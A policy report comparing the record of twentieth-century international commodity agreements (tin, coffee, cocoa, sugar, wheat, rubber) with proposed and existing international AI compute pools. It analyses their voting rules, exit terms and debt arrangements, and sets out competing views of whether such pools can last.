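# What Failed Commodity Agreements Predict About International AI Compute Pools

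## How commodity agreements worked and how they ended

An international commodity agreement is a treaty by which governments, usually of both exporting and importing countries, try to influence the world price of a raw material. In the twentieth century, governments tried this for tin, coffee, cocoa, sugar, wheat, rubber and several other goods. The World Bank's *New shocks, old tools*, by John Baffes and Shane Streifel, counts nearly thirty schemes outside the oil market. Most collapsed, and a few closed after completing a limited task. Only OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, still manages a commodity in this way.

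Governments and researchers have proposed that groups of countries pool their AI computing power (the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models) or build the strongest models together. Like a commodity agreement, such a pool would need members who contribute, rules they obey and usually a common fund, and it would have to coexist with countries and companies that never joined. How far the resemblance goes depends on how the commodity agreements worked and what went wrong with them.

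### Why governments wanted to manage prices

Raw material prices swing widely because neither producers nor buyers react much to price changes in the short run, as the economist Christopher Gilbert explains in Prakash's *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (2011). Farmers decide how much to plant before they know what price they will get. A chocolate maker hardly cuts its use of cocoa when beans become more expensive, since beans are a small part of the cost of the bar. A small shortfall therefore causes a large price rise. If buyers cut their consumption by 2 percent when the price rises by 10 percent, a harvest that is 5 percent short pushes the price up by about 25 percent.

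Private traders soften these swings by storing goods when prices are low and selling them when prices are high. They soften slumps more than booms, because they have nothing left to sell once their stocks run out. According to Gilbert, this is why commodity prices tend to have long flat bottoms and occasional sharp peaks.

Tin was an extreme case. *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, Witzig's study for the US Bureau of Mines, found that world production and consumption came within 5 percent of each other in only a third of the years from 1910 to 1978. Excluding the Depression and the Second World War, the gap ranged from a surplus of 45 percent of consumption in 1921 to a deficit of 23 percent in 1959. Production adjusted slowly. Small miners took the price as given and dug as much as they could. Large mines kept running at a loss as long as sales covered their operating costs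 and some fixed costs, and governments that owned mines kept them open for the jobs and foreign currency. By the time enough mines had closed to end a surplus, too few remained to meet demand in the next boom.

Some exporters depended on the price of one good for their national solvency. Bolivia drew almost half its export earnings from tin and had the highest costs of any producer in the agreement. Importers had less at stake, but they had an argument for joining, because a price that kept marginal mines open also secured their own supply. The *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982), the last tin treaty, as printed in the Dutch government's Tractatenblad, opens with aims that both sides could accept, namely stable prices and steady growth in export earnings, especially for developing countries.

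Exporters also wanted higher prices, which divided them from importers from the start. Quill (1994), in *The Failure of International Commodity Agreements*, treats most of the official objectives as cover for two real ones, steadier prices and more income for producers. In 1976 the United Nations trade and development conference, UNCTAD, called for prices "remunerative and just to producers and equitable to consumers" and listed ten core commodities that it hoped to bring under treaty. Importing governments suspected that "remunerative and just" meant above the market price. Years of talks produced one new agreement, for natural rubber. Gilbert judges that reducing volatility figured more in the rhetoric of the negotiations than in what the agreements did.

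### The buffer stock and the price band

A buffer stock is a shared store of the commodity. Its manager buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. The treaty, or a council of its members, sets a floor price and a ceiling price, and the range between them is the price band.

In an invented example, mines sell about 100,000 tonnes of a metal a year, the price band runs from $900 to $1,100 a tonne, and the members have given the manager $18 million. In a weak year, the mines produce 8,000 tonnes more than buyers will take at $900. The manager buys the surplus for $7.2 million, which keeps the price at the floor. Two years later, demand has recovered, and at $1,100 buyers want 6,000 tonnes more than the mines can supply. The manager sells them that amount from the stockpile for $6.6 million, which keeps the price at the ceiling. The fund has made $200 on each tonne it sold, less storage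 costs, and still holds 2,000 tonnes.

Now suppose the slump continues. The manager buys another 8,000 tonnes each year for $7.2 million, so the money lasts two and a half years. The manager then holds 20,000 tonnes and no cash. If the price drops to $700, metal that cost $18 million is worth $14 million, and selling it would push the price lower still. A manager who had borrowed to keep buying would also owe the banks.

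The tin agreement, which came into force in 1956, split its price band into three sectors. As Witzig describes the rules, the manager had to buy below the floor until the price recovered or the funds ran out, and had to sell above the ceiling until the price fell or the tin ran out. In the lower sector the manager could trade to slow a fall, as long as purchases exceeded sales. In the upper sector the manager could trade to slow a rise, as long as sales exceeded purchases. In the middle sector the manager stayed out of the market unless the members' council gave permission. Under the fifth agreement, which began in 1976, producing countries had to contribute 20,000 tonnes of tin or the cash equivalent to the stock, and consuming countries could add the same amount. World mine output in 1978 was about 235,000 tonnes, so the compulsory contribution was about one month of production.

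A price ceiling is harder to defend than a floor. Members or banks can always advance more money to buy metal and support the floor, but the manager can defend the ceiling only by selling metal already in stock. The fifth tin agreement started with very little tin. Its manager sold all of it in early 1977 to try to hold the ceiling, and the buffer stock then held only cash for years while the market price stayed high. Speculators can make this worse. Gilbert notes that if they think the stock is too small, they have reason to buy all of it at the announced ceiling price and wait for the price to jump.

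A guaranteed floor also changes what private traders do. They no longer need to buy in a slump, since the manager will, and a narrow band leaves them little profit from storage. The public fund may end up holding the entire surplus, as Gilbert says happened under the last tin agreement before it collapsed in 1985. This makes buffer stocks more expensive, on top of the cost of warehouses and interest.

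### The export quota

An export quota limits how much a member country may export in a given period. It supports the price by keeping goods off the market, without a shared stockpile or fund.

Suppose four countries export 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 tonnes of the invented metal at $1,000 a tonne, earning $100 million in all. They each agree to cut exports by 10 percent, so the smallest may now ship 9,000 tonnes. If each 1 percent cut in supply raises the price by 2 percent, the price rises to $1,200 and the four earn $108 million from 90,000 tonnes.

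The smallest country's share of that is $10.8 million. If it quietly goes back to exporting 10,000 tonnes, the price falls only to $1,180 and it earns $11.8 million, at the expense of the other three. Each member has the same incentive, and if all of them act on it, the price returns to $1,000. The members can lose money even if they all comply. At $1,200, a fifth country that never signed can profitably open mines. Once it exports 10,000 tonnes, the price is back at $1,000, and the four members earn $90 million from their reduced exports, less than they earned before the agreement.

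Governments mostly limited exports because they found production hard to control. Thousands of small farmers grow coffee and cocoa, and yields vary with the weather, but in many countries a state marketing board bought the whole crop and could decide how much to export. According to Gilbert, the main economic difference between quotas and buffer stocks is who pays to store the surplus. Under quotas, each exporting country pays to store its own, which gives it a reason to grow less the next year. Under a buffer stock, the common fund pays, so that reason disappears. Quotas can force supply down when prices are low, but they cannot force anyone to supply more when prices are high.

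The tin agreement used both export quotas and a buffer stock, and tied them together. Its council could impose quotas for one calendar quarter at a time, and only if it expected the buffer stock to hold at least 5,000 tonnes when the quarter began. Each country's quota was based on its production or exports over the last four quarters in which no controls applied. The council could impose penalties on offenders, such as cutting their next quota or requiring an extra contribution to the buffer stock, but otherwise it relied on each government to control its own exporters. The cocoa agreement of 1972 also combined a buffer stock with quotas. The coffee and sugar agreements used only quotas, and the rubber agreement used only a buffer stock. Wheat had a third arrangement after 1949, under which exporters promised to sell at no more than a maximum price and importers promised to pay no less than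 a minimum.

### Two blocs with equal votes

The voting rules in commodity agreements came largely from the Havana Charter of 1948, a treaty that would have created an international trade organization. The major nations never ratified it, but governments treated its chapter on commodities as authoritative. The chapter required that importing countries have as many votes as exporting ones. It also allowed an agreement only where a surplus threatened to cause serious hardship for producers or widespread unemployment that market forces would not correct in time.

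In the tin council, the producer and consumer blocs each had 1,000 votes. Each country got five votes, plus more according to its share of production or consumption. In 1979 Malaysia held 363 of the producers' votes and the United States 257 of the consumers', while Ireland held the minimum of five. Some decisions, such as changing how much tin the stock had to hold before quotas could begin, needed two thirds of the votes in each bloc, so either bloc could block them. Bolivia pressed for a higher floor price whenever its costs rose. From 1976 to 1980 the council repeatedly raised the price band too late, so the market price never fell far enough for the stock's manager to buy tin again. Bargaining between the blocs is a likely reason for the delay, though Witzig reports only that the changes came late.

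### The record

The fullest tally, by John Baffes, Peter Nagle and Shane Streifel, lists 22 schemes that began before or during the Second World War and seven that began after it. Their work underlies a special chapter in the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025). Besides treaties among governments, the list includes cartels of aluminum and copper companies and programs that Brazil ran alone to prop up the price of coffee. Most of the earlier schemes had only producers as members. The seven later ones were treaties, and nearly all of them included importers.

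*International Commodity Agreements and Cartels* (Baffes, Nagle and Streifel, 2025) finds that some schemes met their objectives but that all "ended or collapsed", often with more volatile prices afterward. *Policy Lessons from International Commodity Agreements* (Baffes, Nagle and Streifel, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for every agreement outside oil. Both statements group two kinds of ending together, and the earlier list shows a third. The World Bank reports that the outbreak of the Second World War stopped four schemes (aluminum, copper, timber and beef) that had been raising or steadying prices until then. Nobody knows how long those four would have lasted without the war.

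The World Bank gives these dates and causes for the seven postwar agreements. The start dates are those of the original treaties, though governments renewed several of them.

| Agreement | Years | Main tools | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1949–71 | Maximum and minimum price promises | Did not stabilize prices; collapsed early in the 1970s price boom |
| Sugar | 1953–84 | Export quotas | New producers gained market share; the European Community, an outsider, had become the largest net exporter |
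| Tin | 1954–85 | Buffer stock, export quotas | New producers and a switch to aluminum; the buffer stock ran out of money |
| Coffee | 1962–89 | Export quotas | Disputes among members and the rise of Viet Nam as an exporter |
| Cocoa | 1964–65 | Export quotas | A bumper crop in its first year |
| Cocoa | 1972–93 | Buffer stock, export quotas | Ran through its funds; the largest producer and the largest consumer were not members |
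| Natural rubber | 1979–99 | Buffer stock | Major producers withdrew after the Asian financial crisis |

Members of these agreements produced on average about 65 percent of the world's output of the commodity covered, though only about 20 percent for wheat. The agreements therefore usually left a third or more of world supply uncovered, even before new producers appeared.

Overall, the agreements did little to stabilize prices. A World Bank chapter compared the size of year-to-year price changes in years with and without an agreement. Under agreements, prices moved less for tin and wheat, more for sugar, and about as much for coffee, cocoa and rubber. The result for wheat is partly due to timing, because the agreement lapsed just as the turbulent 1970s began. Judgments of individual agreements are also unreliable. The same chapter describes the rubber agreement in one place as having stabilized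 prices and in another as having failed to.

The agreements seem to have had more effect on the level of prices. An earlier World Bank review, *The rise and collapse of international supply management*, compared average inflation-adjusted prices in the three years before and after each collapse. Prices fell by about half for sugar, tin and both main kinds of coffee, rose for cocoa and wheat, and stayed the same for rubber. This suggests that the sugar, tin and coffee agreements had been holding prices up. But part of the fall in coffee prices came from stocks that exporting countries had built up under their quotas and released in 1989, which Gilbert says depressed prices for five years.

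Explanations of the failures differ mainly in emphasis. The IMF (1999) attributed the collapses of the 1980s and 1990s to the cost of keeping the schemes going, which became unsustainable. The World Bank's economists trace the failures to an underlying contradiction in the design. A higher or steadier price draws in production from outside, rewards members who break their quotas and leads consumers to use less or switch to substitutes. The better the agreement works, the stronger these pressures become and the more it costs to resist them.

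### Schemes that closed in good order

A few schemes avoided this. After the tin price collapsed in 1920, the governments of the Federated Malay States and the Netherlands East Indies held large stocks they had bought in failed attempts to support the market. In 1921 they formed the Bandoeng Pool and, together with the smelter at Singapore, kept about 17,000 long tons off the market, some 15 percent of that year's world output. They began selling in 1923, as prices recovered, and had sold everything by 1925, when the pool ended. Witzig, following an earlier historian of tin, attributes part of the price rise to the pool and the rest to growing consumption.

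The Copper Export Association did similar work with export quotas among four exporters. It formed in 1918 to clear the copper left over from the war and disbanded in 1924 after doing so. Britain bought the entire exportable wool clip of Australia, New Zealand and South Africa from 1916 to 1920 and ended the contract on schedule. Britain ran another purchase scheme with the same three countries from 1940 to 1946, and the members then sold off the surplus in an orderly way.

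These schemes had between two and four members. Most of them dealt with existing stocks or, in the case of wool, with a wartime need that everyone expected to end, so the members could tell when the job was done. Selling down an old stock also gives outsiders little reason to open new mines, since the stock will reach the market sooner or later. The World Bank review's section on short-term and long-term objectives likewise finds that attempts at an orderly passage out of a crisis have often succeeded, while schemes with long-term price aims have rarely survived in working form. These schemes did succeed, but they had an easier task than an agreement that had to hold a price for decades.

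### Bodies that outlived their purpose

Several commodity organizations outlasted their price controls. By the time of UNCTAD's *Intergovernmental Producer-Consumer Cooperation in Commodities in Mid1990s* (1998), only the cocoa and rubber agreements still had provisions for stabilizing the market. Those for coffee, sugar and grains had become what UNCTAD calls administrative agreements, which provide a place for consultation and collect and publish statistics. The coffee organization, for example, publishes a daily indicator price and requires a certificate of origin for every export by a member. The 1993 cocoa agreement needed ratification by importers with 60 percent of imports but reached only 54.56 percent, so the governments that had ratified it put it into force provisionally among themselves. In the World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*, Baffes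 and Streifel call the surviving bodies a useful legacy of the agreements because they preserve expertise and give producers and consumers a neutral place to meet.

### Four ways to fail, and four tests

The agreements in the table ended in four ways, often in combination. Outside competition means that producers not bound by the agreement, or makers of a substitute, win customers because the agreement has raised the price. Cheating means that a member sells more than its quota while the others hold back. Exit means that a member decides it would do better alone and withdraws its supply, its money or both. Insolvency means that the common fund runs out of cash or credit while the market is still moving against it.

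This report uses four tests of whether an arrangement among countries holds together: its members stay, they keep their promises, the common fund can pay its debts, and the members get what the scheme was for. The tests apply to a pool of AI chips as well as to a stock of tin. A scheme can pass some and fail others, so "collapse" and "success" are too blunt to describe the outcomes. The Bandoeng Pool passed all four. Governments extended the 1972 cocoa agreement four times, so most members stayed, but its fund ran out of money and the price left the target range.

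The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because members did not always want the same thing. The first stated aim of the last tin agreement was to adjust world production to consumption and ease the difficulties caused by a surplus (United Nations Treaty Series, 1982). But exporters hoped for a higher price and importers for a steady supply at a fair price, so a price near the ceiling could satisfy Bolivia and disappoint the United States.

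## The AI compute pools proposed and in operation

The International Tin Council kept tin off the market to hold up its price. Governments that talk about pooling compute mostly want to assemble more of it than any of them could afford alone, because of the way the costs of AI arise.

### Why countries want to share the cost

An AI developer pays for computing to train a model and then to run it. Training happens once and uses thousands of chips for months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, requires chips whenever somebody uses it. The cost of inference rises with the number of users, but training costs the same whether the model has a million users or a billion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for pooling on this difference. The memo has 29 authors, and its lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin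 AI Governance Initiative.

They project that the leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. If a country of 60 million people paid for the 2028 run alone, it would cost $110 per person. If ten such countries split the cost, each would pay $11 per person and get the whole model, since one member's use doesn't leave less for the others. Each would still pay for its own inference, where pooling saves much less.

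These projections start from one model, xAI's Grok-4, and assume that past growth of 2.4-fold a year continues. Others expect faster growth. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, anticipated training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects runs costing $1 billion to $10 billion around 2028, and estimates that the cluster of chips costs about ten times as much as the run. A developer that wants to remain among the makers of the strongest models also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and a successor model, on top of the run itself.

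A few countries have most of the advanced AI chips. An estimated three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14 percent in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Abecassis and colleagues put the European Union's share at 5 percent. By their count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. The H100 is the usual unit for such comparisons.

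The gap has probably not narrowed since then. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for Carnegie, puts 2026 spending on compute clusters by the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion. All the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than one site that Amazon and Anthropic run in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported large AI clusters.

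Governments and researchers have responded with schemes that differ widely in who joins, what members contribute, what they promise not to do and how they vote. The schemes also differ in what happens when a member leaves or the project cannot pay its debts, though most barely cover this.

### Europe's shared supercomputers

EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating governments, buys and runs supercomputers. It is the closest thing to a compute pool already in operation. Its members contribute money and sites. Jupiter, its machine in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips, and France is due to host another, Alice Recoque. An EU regulation established EuroHPC, so its members have had to settle in law how they vote and who is liable for its debts. The backers of the proposals described below have not yet had to settle these questions.

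Membership does not limit what countries do outside the pool. France, for example, has separately announced €109 billion of AI investment commitments and is pursuing a data center venture worth more than $30 billion with the United Arab Emirates.

The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories", data centers with around 100,000 AI chips each. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected all five by 2027. By June 2026 they were still only planned, and the Carnegie Endowment thought the long consultation and planning process would probably make them far slower to build than commercial sites. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips. Counting each chip as one H100, that is six times what the G7 countries other than the United States had in October 2025, but less than half of what the United States had. The EU has committed over €20 billion to the supercomputers and gigafactories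 together, roughly 3 percent of what the big American companies are spending in 2026 alone.

### A partnership of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues propose using these machines as the base for a more ambitious joint project to build frontier models without the United States or China. They address the proposal to "bridge powers", which others call middle powers. These countries have good researchers and substantial computing resources but cannot sustain a frontier program alone.

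They argue that such countries must choose between two kinds of vulnerability. If a country buys American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off. Countries that limit their use of AI to avoid that dependence fall behind economically and militarily. Free models that anyone can download help only in part, since their developers may restrict military use and governments may one day stop the release of the strongest ones. Countries that each back their own national champion duplicate one another's costs. A partnership is the only option that the memo rates well on capability, sovereignty and cost.

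The memo names no members but allows different levels of commitment, from founders to research partners. Members would contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff, and might receive licensing rights in proportion to their contributions, as at CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would not promise to stop training models at home. The founders would decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or publish them.

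The memo gives little detail on how the partnership would make decisions. Member governments would oversee the project, and appointed managers would run it with some independence, to avoid the long consensus processes that have slowed earlier joint ventures. The memo has no voting formula, no terms for a member that leaves and no rule on debts. It comes closest to addressing these gaps when it describes the investment as "not all-or-nothing", because the data centers, trained staff and datasets would be useful even if the partnership never reached the frontier. That is a fair point about the project's total value, but it does not settle which member would keep the data centers.

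The reasons for wanting such a partnership are stronger than the evidence that it could succeed. The memo's best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes a Canadian or French scientist who has spent a career in California, whom the partnership would have to persuade to move. According to the memo, existing and planned computing capacity is likely to be enough for frontier models in the next few years, but keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. The memo also assumes that American companies will keep selling the chips.

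### What governments signed in 2026

As of early December 2026, no group of middle powers appears to have signed an agreement to pool compute. In September, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* described their assets as still fragmented across national projects and proposed pooling only the capabilities that need scale.

Governments did sign several broader agreements. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, founded the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose stated purpose is international cooperation and governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an AI defense center meant to share good practice and develop practical solutions (The Express Tribune, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense*, 2026).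 Neither report mentions shared computing capacity.

The largest effort that includes the United States is Pax Silica, which Washington launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centers. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries as members, besides the EU and Taiwan. In the launch declaration, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, members say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. They also speak of coordinating enforcement of their own rules on sensitive technology and protecting private investment from "state-backed overcapacity". But Pax Silica has no quotas or shared stockpile.

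Ten members went a little further in November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology. The ten are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

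Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that at least three Pax Silica members have made funding commitments, but Bean found that no clear public-private partnerships had yet resulted. The commitments are not binding, and a member that lost interest could stop attending meetings with no shared debt to settle.

### Carnegie's coalition

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy regard Pax Silica as a good first step toward a wider coalition of democracies. The United States would lead the coalition, which would include India and allies such as Canada, Japan, Australia, Britain and the EU countries. They propose "a loose network of partners" with no formal international structure, so the plan includes no votes, exit terms or common debts.

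In this scheme, companies buy the chips and governments contribute places to put them. In the paper's financial model, which compares the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, the wait for a power connection and permits affects returns more than electricity prices or taxes do. A one-year delay costs such a center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, over 5 percent of its value. The same center would take almost eighteen months longer to build in Germany than in the United States. Members would therefore contribute faster permits, spare power, and capital through joint investment funds. They would also screen each other's investments more quickly and avoid tariffs on each other's equipment.

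Members would not promise to hold anything back from one another. But the Carnegie Endowment paper describes how a group that hosts a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the power OPEC's members have over oil, and use it against everyone else. Even a single-digit percentage of world supply might be enough, if the group could credibly threaten to switch it off.

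That is far below the share of world output that commodity agreements covered, and most of those agreements still could not hold a price for long. Outsiders have years to respond to a managed price, but a sudden shutdown would hurt customers before anyone could build a replacement. A bloc that often threatened a shutdown would lose that advantage, because its customers would start to build elsewhere.

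### Belfield's allied project

Belfield proposes a joint project called a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. Its members would be the United States and allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France. Large AI and chip companies would join as partners. The allies would share the cost and supply what the United States lacks, including chip-making machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

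The project would start with a pilot. Governments would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it came to market, build one cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would decide every one or two years whether to pay for another cluster. Belfield compares this with CERN, which has built a series of ever larger machines. For the partnership as a whole, he prefers the comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with several allies whose level of access depended on what they paid.

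He considers having members decide by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted according to contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks all three could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, and that Washington would accept neither outcome. So the US government would make the decisions, and would notify and consult the allies.

The allies' real influence would come from the fact that they "could always withdraw participation", so the project would have to act in a way that most of them could accept. But a departing ally would have little to take home, because the clusters would be in the United States. Belfield does not work out what it would get back, or whether it could still use the models it had helped to pay for.

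In a footnote, he says governments would probably borrow to pay for the project, and an allied project would spread that debt over several national budgets. Lenders might prefer this, because several medium-sized loans are safer than one enormous one. Each government would owe its own lenders, and the project itself need not borrow. This arrangement leaves open who would cover a missing contribution.

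The project restricts nobody until its fourth phase, when private and national projects are supposed to join it. Belfield insists that this would not require a ban on private training. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a set period, and everyone else would get them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Companies could still train whatever they liked on older hardware, but they could hardly reach the frontier with it, so the effect on them would be close to that of a quota.

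### Forethought's draft treaty

The proposal closest to a commodity agreement is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than even human experts can. Forethought, a research group, calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" after the international satellite organization, and describes it as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details. The proposal includes a plain-English draft treaty, so it answers more of the practical questions than any other.

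The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that make essential parts of the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. Other countries could buy shares, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its models, and would put half its computing capacity in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

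Members would agree to train models with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) only with the project's approval and under its oversight. That threshold is about 50 times Belfield's figure for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The project would check that the model did not gain the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree, and it could adjust the threshold as technology changed.

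Countries outside the project would face the same limit if they wanted to trade. Those that stayed below it and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would get access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all AI-related trade. Commodity agreements usually had no comparable way to put pressure on outsiders.

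Each founder would invest in proportion to its share of ownership. The United States would own 52 percent, and the eight other founders would own 15 percent between them. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far more than Belfield or the Oxford-led group expects. At that price, the eight would owe $150 billion, or nearly $19 billion each on average.

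### Who could outvote whom

Another 10 percent of the equity in Forethought's proposal would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone with its 52 percent.

Major decisions, which include choosing the AI company, releasing a model, changing the treaty and ruling that a country is not in good standing, need two thirds of the votes (66.7 percent). If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 percent, which is just enough. If one of the eight held even half a percent and voted against, the remaining founders would need support from countries that joined later. All the other countries together have 48 percent, so the United States can block any decision.

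But companies and individuals could buy shares without getting a vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 percent, and could pass major decisions alone. It could also do so at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent. It would lose that power only once countries had bought more than one of those 23 points.

Countries in good standing that have not joined may also have no votes, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. The American share could then be even higher.

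| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Share of all nine founders | Can the US pass major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

These figures assume the treaty would require two thirds of the votes members can cast. If it requires two thirds of all equity, the United States stays at 52 percent and always needs allies. The draft does not specify which.

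The main text of Forethought's proposal adds a second condition, that two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree to a major decision. Any four founders could therefore stop the United States. This is a real check, much like the veto that each bloc held in the tin council. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition, along with two physical safeguards from the main text. One is a set of kill switches in the data centers, accessible to the leaders of every founding country. The other divides the encrypted model among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed.

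The draft has no withdrawal clause and no rule on debts. Under its terms, the arrangement is interim and would be replaced within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Until then, a founder that wanted to leave would not know whether it could recover its investment, whether the 10^27 limit still bound it, or whether it would count as a country in good standing. Deciding whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, so Washington could do it alone in some of the cases above.

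### Capacity-sharing schemes and restriction agreements

Jupiter's network is a capacity-sharing scheme. Its members add resources to a common facility and stay free to act outside it, so they can build as many data centers of their own as they like. Forethought's treaty is a restriction agreement, under which a member has to ask before it trains a large model in its own data center. Members of a restriction agreement promise to hold back, as exporters did under the tin and coffee quotas, and such promises tempt them to cheat. Members of a capacity-sharing scheme can still fail to pay, but they have no limit to evade.

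Two schemes are harder to classify. Belfield's project starts by sharing capacity but would become a restriction agreement if chip makers reserved their newest chips for it. Pax Silica so far neither shares capacity nor restricts supply, but it would become restrictive if its working groups led members to set common limits on sales to outsiders.

| Scheme | Type | Members' limits outside the pool | Votes | Leaving and debts |
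|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC and the gigafactories (supercomputers in operation, gigafactories planned) | Capacity-sharing | None | Under EU regulation | Under EU regulation |
| Middle-power partnership of Abecassis and colleagues (proposal) | Capacity-sharing | None | No formula | No terms |
| Carnegie's Compute Coalition (proposal) | Capacity-sharing, mostly through companies | None | None | No terms; no formal body to leave |
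| Belfield's allied project (proposal) | Capacity-sharing first, restriction later | Newest chips go to the project first | US decides, allies consulted | Free to leave, no settlement terms; each government borrows for itself |
| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought (draft treaty) | Restriction, with a shared project | No training above 10^27 FLOP without approval | By equity, 52% for the US | No terms |
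| Pax Silica (signed, not binding) | Neither so far | None binding | None | No common debts |

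## Three views of what the record shows

Most of the AI proposals have no terms for a member's departure or rules on debts. How much that matters depends on how one reads the commodity record. Some readers conclude that pools of sovereign states break up because their members' interests drift apart. Others would reject the comparison, since commodity agreements restricted supply and a compute pool adds to it. A third view is that either kind of scheme can last, depending on its terms.

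Nobody appears to have applied the commodity record to compute pools in print. Journalists compare compute with oil, but as something to trade. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that the hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chip doubled within months, and that the exchange operators ICE and CME plan to sell futures contracts on computing power. Economists who study commodity agreements do not discuss AI. The AI proposals cite CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus or the satellite organization Intelsat as precedents, and mention OPEC in passing at most. The inference from tin and coffee to AI chips is therefore this report's own, and some of the people whose arguments appear below have never made it.

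### Pools of sovereign states break up

Gilbert (1996) subtitled his article *International Commodity Agreements* "An obituary notice". The argument for such a verdict starts from the fact that a bargain can be fair when it is signed and unfair a year later. Gilbert's 2011 chapter for Prakash applies this to price promises like those in the wheat agreement. Suppose grain exporters promise to charge no more than $110 a tonne and importers promise to pay no less than $90. At signing, neither side expects to gain at the other's expense, or the other would have refused. If the market price then rises to $150, the exporters lose $40 on every tonne they sell under the agreement. If it falls to $60, the importers overpay by $30. The losing side wants to renegotiate or walk away, and the bigger its loss, the harder its own farmers or consumers push for this. The promises therefore hold best when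 prices are stable and there is little need for them.

Such an agreement cannot force the losing side to stay, and the members it needs most may have the least reason to do so. Low-cost producers could make money at a lower price by selling more, and the commodity agreements had no way to pass them part of the other members' gains. Gilbert therefore describes these producers as often the least committed to controls. In a compute pool, the equivalent would be a member with strong laboratories and plenty of chips, which could do reasonably well alone.

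This problem gets worse because quotas that reflect an old pattern of trade fit the market less well each year, and any revision takes something from a member that has a vote. According to the World Bank, the central lesson of nearly a century of agreements is that "markets adjust faster than institutions can manage them".

The collapse of one agreement also makes the collapse of others more likely. Gilbert argued in *International commodity control*, a 1995 World Bank paper, that governments once solved problems in their agreements because they believed price stabilization could work. After the tin market collapsed in 1985, many believed it could not. Producers became less willing to settle difficulties in the remaining agreements, and importing governments grew more suspicious that those agreements served nobody. The agreements depended partly on confidence, and tin's failure damaged confidence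 in the coffee and cocoa agreements too.

On new proposals to manage commodity prices over the long term, the World Bank warns that "history urges caution". In 2020 John Baffes went further in the World Bank's *Set up to fail?* and predicted that OPEC's agreements would probably succumb to the same forces that ended other commodity agreements. That has not happened so far. By 2026 Baffes and colleagues were contrasting OPEC's endurance with the failure of the other pacts, so even the people who have done most to document the failures do not support the claim that such schemes always break up.

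Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) comes nearest to making this case about AI. Leicht, a colleague of the Carnegie Endowment researchers who proposed the Compute Coalition, wrote it just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. The US acted for domestic reasons, and its allies lost access as a side effect. Leicht asks what middle powers would have to do to build their own frontier model, and roughly estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years, more than any one of their governments could fund.

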